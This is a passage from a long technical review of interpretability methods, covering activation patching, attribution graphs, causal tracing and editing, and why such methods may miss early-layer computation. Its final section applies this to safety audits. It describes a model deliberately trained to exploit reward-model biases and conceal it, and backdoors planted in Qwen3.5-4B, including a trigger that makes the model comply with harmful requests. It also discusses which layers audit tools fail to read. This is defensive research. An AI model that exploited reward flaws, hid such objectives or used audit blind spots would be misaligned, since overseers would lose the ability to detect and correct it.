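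This is good evidence that a saturated score can erase differences between layers, but weak evidence that the bias is in layer 8. In the study's main results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the effect was larger in the last language layer than in the first or middle one. These results are labelled as logit differences, but their total effect of about −0.115 matches the value the study reports elsewhere for the probability, while the value for the logit difference is −0.890.

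Saturation can hide particular components, though it does not inherently favour any depth. Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching could detect the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the right name and sit at the very end of GPT-2 small. Using probability as the score, they missed one of the heads when the corrupted prompt swapped the repeated name. The model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head in layer 11 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the starting probability was only 0.0005 and they missed both heads. Using the logit difference, they detected both heads in both experiments.

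### Effects on later tokens and intermediate steps

Most of the experiments described so far score a single token, usually the next one. Suppose a model has just written a line of verse that ends in "night", and a component stores "light" as the last word of the next line. The next line will begin with "The" with or without the component, so the component has no effect on the next token. Its effect appears only when the model reaches the end of that line.

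A study of planning therefore has to score the later word. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that Hanna and Ameisen, in studying rhymes, required evidence that the model represents the later word before writing it and that this representation affects whether the model writes it.

A one-token score can miss effects of early and middle layers that the last layer cannot have. No layer follows the last one, so it can influence later tokens only through the token the model outputs next. Earlier layers can also store information that attention heads use at later positions.

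*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a more general argument against judging every component by its effect on the output. Most causal methods count something as a cause if the result would have been different without it. Mueller points out that a result can depend on one step, and that step on an earlier one, without the result depending on the earlier one. In an example from philosophy, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder.

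Suppose component A in a network makes component B add 3 to the score and component C subtract 3. The score depends on B, and B depends on A, but removing A doesn't change the score. A's total effect is exactly zero, so this is not an estimation error caused by cancelling gradients. Someone who wants to know where B's signal came from still needs to know about A.

Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, which has six layers. Marks and colleagues had traced how the model continues a numbered list, using sparse autoencoder features as the circuit's parts and the logits as the score. A layer 3 feature that responds to succession, such as 4 after 3, appeared in their circuit with no inputs. When Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the score, it revealed features for individual numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2.

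The earlier circuit had therefore left out the first half of the network for this feature, a clear case of late-layer bias caused by the choice of score. But this is only one feature in a very small model, and Mueller labelled the new features by hand. The new circuit also contained features for citations, which may reflect the particular texts used rather than how the model recognises succession in general. Mueller acknowledges that including every local influence would make circuits too large to understand, and recommends using more varied data and testing on separate datasets to help decide which influences to keep.

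Mueller also argues that methods that alter one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes, the same problem that OR gates and backup components pose for ablation. He thinks missing even a few causes matters because some kinds of computation may be more redundant than others, so the missing causes would not be a random sample. His argument does not establish that the redundant causes are in early layers. He also says that nobody had yet shown that large language models contain groups of fully redundant, simultaneously active components, and that parallel contributions usually add up and so remain detectable.

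### Parts that do several jobs

Researchers often test whole attention heads or MLP layers, which can perform several unrelated functions. If one function of an MLP layer raises the logit difference by 3 and another lowers it by 3, patching the whole layer leaves the difference unchanged, whatever the layer's depth.

One solution is to patch a single direction within a component and leave the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search (Geiger et al., 2023) learns a direction whose value controls the behaviour. However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can change the output through a pathway that the intact model does not use.

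A small network illustrates the problem. It receives a number x and has three hidden units:

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

H3 carries x to the output. H1 also contains x, but the output ignores it. H2 could affect the output, but it is always zero. Now take an input of 1 and patch in values from an input of 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
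|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| H3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Equal parts of H1 and H2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The third patch produces the right answer without changing H3. The value along its direction differs between the inputs because the direction includes H1, and changing that value can change the output because the direction includes H2. The patch therefore converts unused information in H1 into activity in H2.

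Makelov and colleagues found such a direction on the indirect object task. It appeared to encode the position of the names, even though it was in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the circuit. They argue that any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream is likely to contain a similar direction. It is possible, though they consider it implausible, that all these layers really contain pairs of signals that cancel out. They also found a direction for name position that passed further tests, and argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

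Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. Under the test for an illusion, a direction counts as illusory if patching only the part of it that the output weights can read has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction. When Wu and colleagues applied this test to H3, the correct direction in the small network, patching the readable part gave an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejected H3. They conclude that a real representation can extend into directions that later weights do not read, and that this is normal in networks.

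Their example is less damaging than it seems. The 1.8 comes from patching the readable part without rescaling it to unit length. Wu and colleagues say that the original code did rescale it and that this would make the mismatch even larger. In this network, though, rescaling changes the output to 5, which removes the mismatch. The misleading direction also gives 5, so both pass the rescaled test. A network with a single output is too simple to settle whether the test works.

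Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experimental evidence. The directions in MLP layers produced the intended change of answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 performs the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the change in logit difference, which can be substantial even when the answer stays the same.

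Whatever the effect is called, it can lead researchers to place a computation in the wrong layer. H2 is zero on every input, so the intact network can't be using it to carry x. A successful patch along one direction is therefore weak evidence that a layer normally performs the computation, particularly if patching the whole layer has little effect. The false positive occurs in a layer between the components that write and read a signal, so it shifts credit toward the middle of a circuit, wherever in the network that is.

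### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use much smaller parts than heads and layers. Their attribution graphs show how individual features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Building one takes four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the MLP outputs using a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.
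2. Run the original model on a prompt, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
3. Fix the attention patterns and normalization scales at their values on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, which become the edges of the graph.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

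Step 3 removes from the graph any influence that components have on where heads attend. Suppose an attention head copies a value of 4 to the last position with a weight of 1. Without an earlier component, E, the weight would be 0 and the head would copy nothing. If the weight stays fixed at 1, the graph shows a contribution of 4 from the copied word and none from E.

Attribution graphs can trace a prediction to an earlier token without showing why the model attended to that token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku read "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicted "Sally", the graph showed that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model had attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but did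 not show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

Treating attention as constant leaves out the influences on where a head attends, which must come before that head. A graph can therefore keep the late features that use the copied information and lose the earlier ones that selected it. The method was still in use in 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that it gives exact direct effects but omits effects on attention patterns, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also treats attention as constant.

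Tracing also stops at error terms, because they have outputs in the graph but no inputs. Errors can occur at any layer, and the causes they hide are always earlier. In one example graph, built with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues found that 61% of the influence on the output travelled entirely through features and tokens rather than starting at an error. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for each step, was 80% for the same graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were errors, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.

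Graphs also show only active features by default, so they omit suppressed features, even when the suppression is an important part of the explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known people suppress features that represent being unable to answer. Comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about Michael Batkin, an invented person, reveals the suppressed features. The omission has no obvious connection to layer depth.

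Cross-layer features can make a computation appear to happen earlier than it does. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1, because a feature there can write to every later layer. The resulting graph is easier to read and less likely to break at a missing link. But if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the graph wrongly attributes the later layers' work to layer 1.

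### Restoring the missing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain why heads attend where they do. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the product of a query vector at one position and a key vector at another. If both positions are sums of features, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair:

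attention score = sum over pairs of (query feature · W · key feature) + bias and error terms

Here W is the matrix the head uses to compare positions, and each feature is scaled by its activation. The largest terms show which combinations of features attracted the head's attention.

Kamath and colleagues also had to identify which heads carried each edge. Two features many layers apart may be connected by an enormous number of routes through different heads. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge could pass through a chain of heads. But this makes effects through MLPs nonlinear, so the edges through MLPs are harder to interpret and more specific to the prompt.

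In the "Aunt Sally" example, some heads had moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". This allowed later heads to look for the name of an aunt or uncle when the model reached the second "Aunt". To test this, the researchers removed the feature for such names from the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, without changing the information those heads copied. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the new method recovers the earlier step missing from the original graph.

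Others have approached the same problem without attribution graphs. Franco and colleagues look for the signals that cause each head to attend to a particular pair of tokens, using only a single run of the model. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide the joint query-key space into a few interpretable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparser. In the resulting version of GPT-2, 90% of the attribution came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original.

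Kamath and colleagues' method does not fully explain attention, because positions compete in the softmax. A head may attend to one word because something lowered the scores of the others, and the researchers still have to find such cases by hand. On the multiple-choice question, they found that heads responded to features that mark a correct answer, and moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. They could only partly trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

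## Experiments that locate computation by other means

Better prompts and scores can fix particular blind spots, but researchers are still checking one patching or attribution result against another. Some experiments instead plant a mechanism in a known place and search for it. Others damage a model at one depth at a time, rewrite a fact in its weights, or compare where the model holds information with where changing that information affects the answer. These designs share some assumptions with the methods they could check, to varying degrees.

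### Transformers with a planted circuit

Tracr compiles a short algorithm into the weights of a transformer. The algorithm fixes what each head and MLP does, so researchers can compare the circuit a method finds with the true one. However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these transformers look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their capacity.

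To get more realistic models, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues trained new transformers to carry out the same algorithms with the same division of labour. Suppose an algorithm adds two numbers and then checks whether the sum is above 10. On the input (2, 3) it outputs "no", but if we replace the sum with 15, the sum from (7, 8), it outputs "yes". Training pushes the network to change its answer to "yes" as well when we replace the output of the head assigned to addition with that head's output on (7, 8). An earlier version of this training did only this, so other components could still do part of the computation. The new version adds a penalty when swapping the output of an unassigned component changes the answer.

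Their collection has 86 models, of which 85 run Tracr algorithms and one runs a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. On the 16 main models, they tested how well five methods ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC and EAP-IG (attribution patching with averaged gradients) did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Plain attribution patching did poorly, but this may be an artifact of the models' very small gradients. The gradients were perhaps small because training continued until the components matched the algorithm perfectly.

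The comparison gives each method one score per model, so it does not show whether the missed connections were mostly in early layers. Researchers could count the missed connections by layer, since the models and circuits are public and each step of an algorithm has a known layer. The count would be weak evidence about large models, though, because these networks are very small and each performs a single task.

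The benchmark's ground truth does not depend on any attribution score, but its models are trained with the same kind of swap that ACDC uses to test connections, which may give ACDC an advantage. Training also discourages backups, because a swap in an assigned component must change the model's answer whenever it would change the algorithm's. The benchmark therefore largely leaves out redundancy, one of the main reasons methods miss components in ordinary models.

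Models with planted circuits provide a clean test of ablation. When Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues used resample or mean ablation, no component outside the planted circuits changed more than 9% of a model's outputs. With zero ablation, the median outside component in one model changed 75% of them (the outputs were numbers, and a shift of 0.05 counted as a change). This is probably because training lets unassigned components add a constant to the output, which zero ablation removes. In two other models, the false effects they single out came from the final layer, where a head changed 42% of outputs and an MLP changed 11%. A late-layer bias would produce errors like these, but two examples from such shallow networks cannot establish a pattern.

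Circuits traced by hand are a less reliable answer key. Replacing the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer with its output on another sentence stopped the model from giving the right answer on 99.9% of 10,000 indirect object sentences. Neither the published circuit nor the answer key that Conmy and colleagues used for ACDC includes this layer, so a method that ranks it first gets no credit for finding it.

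### Facts written into chosen weights

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023), Chang, Thomason and Jia planted new information in ordinary pretrained models. They used 156 sentences defining things, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they started with a fresh copy of the model. They chose a random 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons, spread over all layers, and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence.

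Five methods then searched for the chosen neurons. The table shows the share of these neurons that four of the methods recovered when the sentence was stored in 0.1% of all neurons and each method could select 0.5% of all neurons. Selecting at random would recover about 0.5% of the chosen neurons.

| Method | How it scores neurons | Share recovered, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learns a mask over many neurons at once | 68–94% |
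| Slimming | Learns a mask over many neurons at once | 70–94% |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients for each neuron | 30–85% |
| Zero-Out | Removes one neuron at a time | 27–91% (three models) |

The fifth method, which ranks neurons by their activations, did worst overall. Chang and colleagues think the two masking methods did best because they evaluate neurons jointly, while the others score each neuron separately. This fits the evidence from OR gates and backup heads that ablating one component at a time can miss components that matter in combination.

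Chang and colleagues' experiment can't reveal a preference for late layers, because they selected the same share of neurons in every layer for each method. The planted neurons were spread roughly evenly over the layers, so this rule also set roughly the right number for each layer, which made the task easier. Recall was lower when they took each method's top neurons from the whole network. One explanation is that the scores are not comparable between layers, so some layers get too many picks and others too few, though the lower overall recall does not show which. The planted neurons in some layers may also have done less of the memorizing, since training a weight does not guarantee that the model relies on it.

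This answer key is more independent than the one in *InterpBench* because it came from ordinary training on a sentence, without swaps or ablations. However, the researchers restricted which neurons the model could use, so the experiment tests whether methods can find a fact but not where the model would have stored it without that restriction.

### Damage at different depths

Chang and colleagues also studied text that GPT-2 XL had memorized during its original training. They used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons to switch off, taking either 0.1% of the neurons from each of 47 layers or all 300 from one layer. Switching off neurons across many layers erased the text much more effectively than switching them off in almost any single layer, which suggests that the memory was distributed.

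The exception was layer 1, where switching off 300 neurons erased the target text but also badly damaged the model's memory of other texts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the bottom layers mainly do basic processing that every text needs.

Removing a layer can harm a model's performance on a task even if that layer has no mechanism specific to the task. Suppose the first layer joins pieces of words into whole words. Without it, every later layer receives vectors unlike those it saw in training, so the model fails at arithmetic, translition and factual recall alike. The failure at arithmetic would not show that the first layer does arithmetic. Swapping layers causes a similar problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which arbitrary swaps greatly harmed performance, and notes that later layers depend strongly on receiving the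 right information from earlier ones.

A comparison with unrelated tasks helps to separate the two explanations:

specific damage = loss on the target task − loss on unrelated tasks

Suppose removing layer 1 lowers accuracy by 30 points on the target task and 28 on the others, while removing layer 20 lowers it by 10 and 1. Removing layer 20 does less damage in total but more that is specific to the target task, 9 points compared with 2. This subtraction is only a rough guide, because if removing an early layer reduces every task to chance, any task-specific work the layer did is hidden. The large total effects of early layers in Chinchilla are similarly ambiguous.

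Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, added noise to layers instead of removing them. They compared two ways of finding the layers that matter when Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer model, solves school mathematics problems. Activation size pointed to late layers. It stayed fairly low up to layer 18 and then grew quickly, and all seven layers they identified as key to reasoning were between layers 20 and 28. But the residual stream usually grows with depth, so its size is poor evidence of where reasoning happens.

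Adding random noise to one layer at a time gave a different result. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in layers 6–9 and 13, and noise in layer 6 eliminated about a third of the model's correct answers. Sahoo and colleagues describe these as middle layers, but layers 6–9 have relative depths of only about 0.2 to 0.3. They propose that the earlier layers do the critical reasoning and the late ones amplify and refine it for the output.

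That proposal goes further than the data allow. The noise test used only 50 problems, and noise in four of the layers seemed to improve accuracy, so chance variation was probably large. The test may also overstate the importance of early layers, because noise added after layer 6, for example, corrupts everything written to the residual stream up to that point, and all later layers read the corrupted version. Sahoo and colleagues did not check whether the noise did similar damage on unrelated tasks. Their results show that activation size and sensitivity to noise can peak at opposite ends of a model, but neither reliably measures where the reasoning takes place.

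A more selective approach cuts the routes between layers and leaves the layers in place. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, did this in a model with 28 layers and 600 million parameters. Each attention or MLP block in this model reads a weighted mixture of earlier states, with weights learned during training, instead of the usual plain sum. To cut a route, Javadov set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. For example, if a block gives weights of 0.2 to the token embeddings, 0.2 to older layers and 0.6 to the current state, cutting the embeddings raises the other two weights to 0.25 and 0.75.

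The task was to look up a value in a short list of pairs and choose it from four options. The table shows how much the log-probability of the right answer fell when Javadov cut four routes in each third of the network.

| Route | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings to MLPs | 6.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Current state to attention | 2.32 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Current state to MLPs | 1.12 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
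| Older layers to attention | 0.08 | −0.08 | 1.73 |

Cuts in the first third did most of the damage, but this is also the effect that broken inputs would best explain. Early MLPs that can't read the embeddings lose direct access to word identity, which almost any task would need. The late effect looks more like part of the lookup, although Javadov did not test other tasks. The small effects in the middle third do not show that its layers do nothing, because cutting a route tests only whether the model relies on that route, and another may carry the same information. The first third also has few older layers to read, so routes from older layers barely exist there.

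The weights were a poor guide to how much damage cutting each input did. MLPs weighted the embeddings less than half as heavily as the current state, but cutting the embeddings did about five times as much damage as cutting the current state. Javadov studied only one trained model of this design, which answered 54% of the questions correctly, so the pattern may not hold for standard transformers.

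### Tracing facts and editing them

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an influential attempt to find where a model stores facts. It is a form of activation patching in which the experimenter adds noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject, such as "Space Needle" in Hase and colleagues' example, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The noise lowers the probability of the right answer. The tracing effect is the share of that loss that the experimenter recovers by restoring the original state at one token and layer.

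The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one state raised it to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 0.54. In practice, Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers together. The model they studied, GPT-J, has 28 layers, so five are almost a fifth of the network and the method gives only an approximate depth.

Average tracing effects were largest in fairly early MLP layers, so Meng and colleagues chose such layers for ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to the output matrix of one MLP layer. ROME works well. If it works because the facts are stored in those layers, an edit to a particular fact should work better in the layers where tracing locates that fact.

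Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

Contrary to expectation, edits at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

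The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably came from the contrast between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. But this can't fully explain why tracing predicted so little. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

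ROME changes an MLP's output at the last token of the subject, and attention then has to carry the change to the position where the model predicts the answer. No attention follows the last MLP, so an edit there cannot reach that position. The poor score at the last layer therefore does not show that facts are absent there, and this kind of editing is biased against the end of the network as a way of locating facts.

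Tracing predicted edit success best when Hase and colleagues trained the model to give the right answer to a prompt with a noised subject, the same kind of input that tracing uses. They attribute the stronger link to the noise. This suggests that tracing may partly measure how a model recovers from noise, which would fit Zhang and Nanda's finding that the peak in GPT-2 XL nearly disappeared when they replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise. But editing success was still unrelated to location when Hase and colleagues repeated their main test with a localisation method that sets internal states to zero.

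Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing for finding which internal states carry a fact, but they consider finding where to intervene to change that fact a separate problem. Layers add information to the residual stream gradually, so an edit in one layer may override what several others have contributed. Many layers could then hold a given fact, even if only some of them actually do. They offer this as a hypothesis and find it surprising, because models tolerate having their layers swapped so poorly.

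Because of this work, Chang and colleagues built their benchmark to test localisation separately from editing. The same distinction matters for claims about late layers. Researchers often confirm that a component matters by changing it and observing the expected change in behaviour. Since the same edit may work almost anywhere, this is weak evidence unless they also show that the edit works less well at other depths.

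### Number information with little measurable effect

A single model can also store information without using it. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), Cacioli studied how models represent the size of numbers. According to Weber's law of human perception, people tell quantities apart by their ratio, so 10 and 20 seem about as different as 100 and 200.

Cacioli measured the distances between a model's internal states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the second half of the 32 layers in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, these distances matched the ratios between the numbers much better than the differences between them. In the Llama layers that fit best, the correlation with the ratio pattern was between 0.93 and 0.96. Someone looking for the layer that handles number size would probably choose one of these.

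To test whether the models use this information, Cacioli asked them which of two quantities was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". A probe supplied a direction in each layer that tracked the logarithm of the number. Cacioli then shifted the internal state along that direction and measured how much the probability of the answer changed, compared with the change from ten random directions:

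specificity = change from the number direction / change from a random direction

| Model and layer | Relative depth | Specificity | Response to larger shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.16 | 4.07 | Steady |
| Llama, layer 23 (best match to ratios) | 0.74 | 1.22 | Flat |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.42 | 2.85 | Steady |
| Mistral, layer 22 (best match to ratios) | 0.71 | 2.29 | Flat |

In Llama, the number direction mattered at layer 5 but had hardly more effect than a random direction at layer 23. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest representation of number are not the ones the model uses to compare numbers. The contrast is much weaker in Mistral, where the earlier of the two layers is close to the middle of the network.

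The effects are also small. At layer 5 in Llama, the average change in probability was 2.8 percentage points. For layer 23, Cacioli gives the change as 1.1 points in one place and 0.1 in another, and only the first agrees with the reported specificity. The comparison was exploratory because the planned version, which used numbers written in digits, had failed. Both models compared those numbers almost perfectly, so an intervention had little room to change their answers.

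Cacioli warns that the direction is uncertain. The probe had 4,096 dimensions in which to fit 26 numbers, so it fitted them perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have done the same. As a check, Cacioli confirmed that the main axis of variation among the numbers was strongly correlated with their logarithm. But even if the direction is correct, the late layers might use number size nonlinearly or spread it over several directions, and shifting the state along one line would miss both possibilities.

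The model might also have nearly finished the comparison by layer 23. If it had already computed which quantity was larger, changing the stored numbers would no longer affect the answer. The unused information at layer 23 could then be left over from that earlier computation. Cacioli instead suggests that the late layers arrange number information for predicting the text that follows. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

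Both models also represented durations and distances by ratio, but they did no better than chance when asked to compare them. Many of these questions mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", and the models' internal states for equal amounts in different units were not alike. The models may have failed to convert the units, which is a simpler explanation than a failure to use what they represented. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it.

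This design is only partly independent of the methods being questioned. It scores each layer without the unembedding or a gradient estimate, but it is still a form of activation patching along a chosen direction. Its results, like the tuned lens's late reading of answers in Llama 3 8B, are evidence against assuming that a computation happens at the layer where a readout is clearest. A stronger test would swap the whole internal state between prompts with different numbers, at every layer, both where the numbers appear and where the model answers. That would remove the dependence on one direction and show at which layer the result of the comparison reaches the answer position.

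## What the blind spots mean for safety audits

Cacioli started with a known behaviour, the model's comparison of two numbers, and asked which layers it depended on. A safety auditor usually doesn't know which behaviour to look for. The auditor is trying to find out whether the model contains a mechanism its developer would not want, such as a hidden goal, a habit of behaving better when it recognises a test, or a backdoor (a behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on). Testing only the model's outputs can miss all of these, because a model may behave well on every prompt the testers try. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason to look inside models, but they also warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

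An auditor who finds something suspicious can investigate further, for example by trying to trigger the behaviour or by searching the training data for its source. When the tools find nothing, the auditor has no such lead, so how far the result can be trusted depends on how often the tools miss a mechanism that is there (the false-negative rate). That rate may differ between early and late layers.

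### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 20% of models contain a hidden mechanism, which is equally likely to be in early or late layers. An audit finds 90% of the late mechanisms but only 30% of the early ones, and it never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have an early mechanism and 100 a late one. The audit finds 30 of the early ones and 90 of the late ones, so 880 models pass, including 80 that should not have:

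chance of a hidden mechanism after a clean result = (70 + 10) / (800 + 70 + 10) = 9.1%

An auditor who assumed the 90% detection rate at every depth would expect 20 missed mechanisms among 820 clean results, or 2.4%. The real risk of a missed mechanism behind a clean result is almost four times as high, and seven in eight of the missed mechanisms are in early layers.

| Detection rate, early | Detection rate, late | Chance of a hidden mechanism after a clean result |
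|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.4% |

Detecting every late-layer mechanism would barely reduce the remaining risk, while doubling the detection rate for early-layer mechanisms would remove about a third of it. Running the same audit twice would help only if its misses were partly random. A tool that can't read early layers will miss the same mechanisms the second time.

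These detection rates are invented. Real ones have to come from exercises in which researchers plant a behaviour in a model and then search for it.

### Which layers the tools read

Many audit tools, including the Jacobian lens, read only part of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of that lens, the J++ lens. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and combines the matrices with weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens's altered backward calculation, which was meant to help with early layers. In their tests, it found intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens, though they present this as a preliminary result.

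Natural language autoencoders go further and describe an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from, reads the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
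3. Training rewards both copies for a small difference between the original and the reconstruction.

Their measure of success is the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance from the mean activation)

The autoencoders' reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The missing 20–40% could include a hidden mechanism with a small signal. Their descriptions also contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the prompt, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on themes that recur over several tokens.

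Each autoencoder reads a single layer, so covering several depths would mean training several autoencoders. On Gemma 3 27B, one training run took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The main tests on three Claude models used a layer two thirds of the way through each model.

| Tool | Relative depth it reads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | About 0.38–0.92 | *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* |
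| Natural language autoencoder | One layer, at about 0.67 or just under 0.5 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoder, in the same audit exercise | One layer, just under 0.5 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Activation oracle (a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation) | 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* |
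| Weight comparison with the J++ lens | About 0.26–1 | *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* |
| Weight comparison to find a trigger | 0 to about 0.23 | *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* |

Linear probes have no fixed depth. Researchers usually fit one at every layer and keep the layer that does best on labelled examples, so poor examples can lead them to choose a poor layer.

Only the trigger search concentrates on the first quarter of the network. The tools for finding goals and behaviours mostly read the middle and late layers, because early readouts are often noise. But an auditor who skips the early layers has no evidence about what is in them.

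### A model with a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately corrupted. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

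An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then audited the model. To succeed, it had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Finding only the chocolate habit did not count. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find this root cause without the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions across the response, and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained at the same layer did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them.

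The result depended on which layer the autoencoder read. The successful one read a layer just before the midpoint. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned the individual biases but never reward models, so an auditor who used that layer would have missed the motive behind the biases. Earlier work on the same model also found features for reward-model bias near the midpoint but not in later layers, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one autoencoder.

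The researchers also used that earlier work to choose the layer. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have no such guide, so the tool would probably do worse in practice than it did in this exercise.

### Backdoors

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares methods for finding a backdoor when the auditor has both the suspect model and the original model it was fine-tuned from. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers. One makes the model bring up whales when it sees a trigger string, and another makes it comply with harmful requests when it sees the rare word "BadMagic". They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways and made a stealthier variant of every model, which gave them 12 settings.

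Their best method takes the matrices that write to the residual stream and subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's. It then uses the J++ lens to translate the directions of greatest difference into words. In 11 of the 12 settings, it ranked a word that named the behaviour in its top ten, out of about 72,600 words. Two other methods compare the models' activations or their output probabilities on ordinary text. The table shows how highly each method ranked a whale-related word in four versions of the whale backdoor.

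| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on normal prompts | Hidden units shuffled | Only the matrices that read the stream retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++ lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
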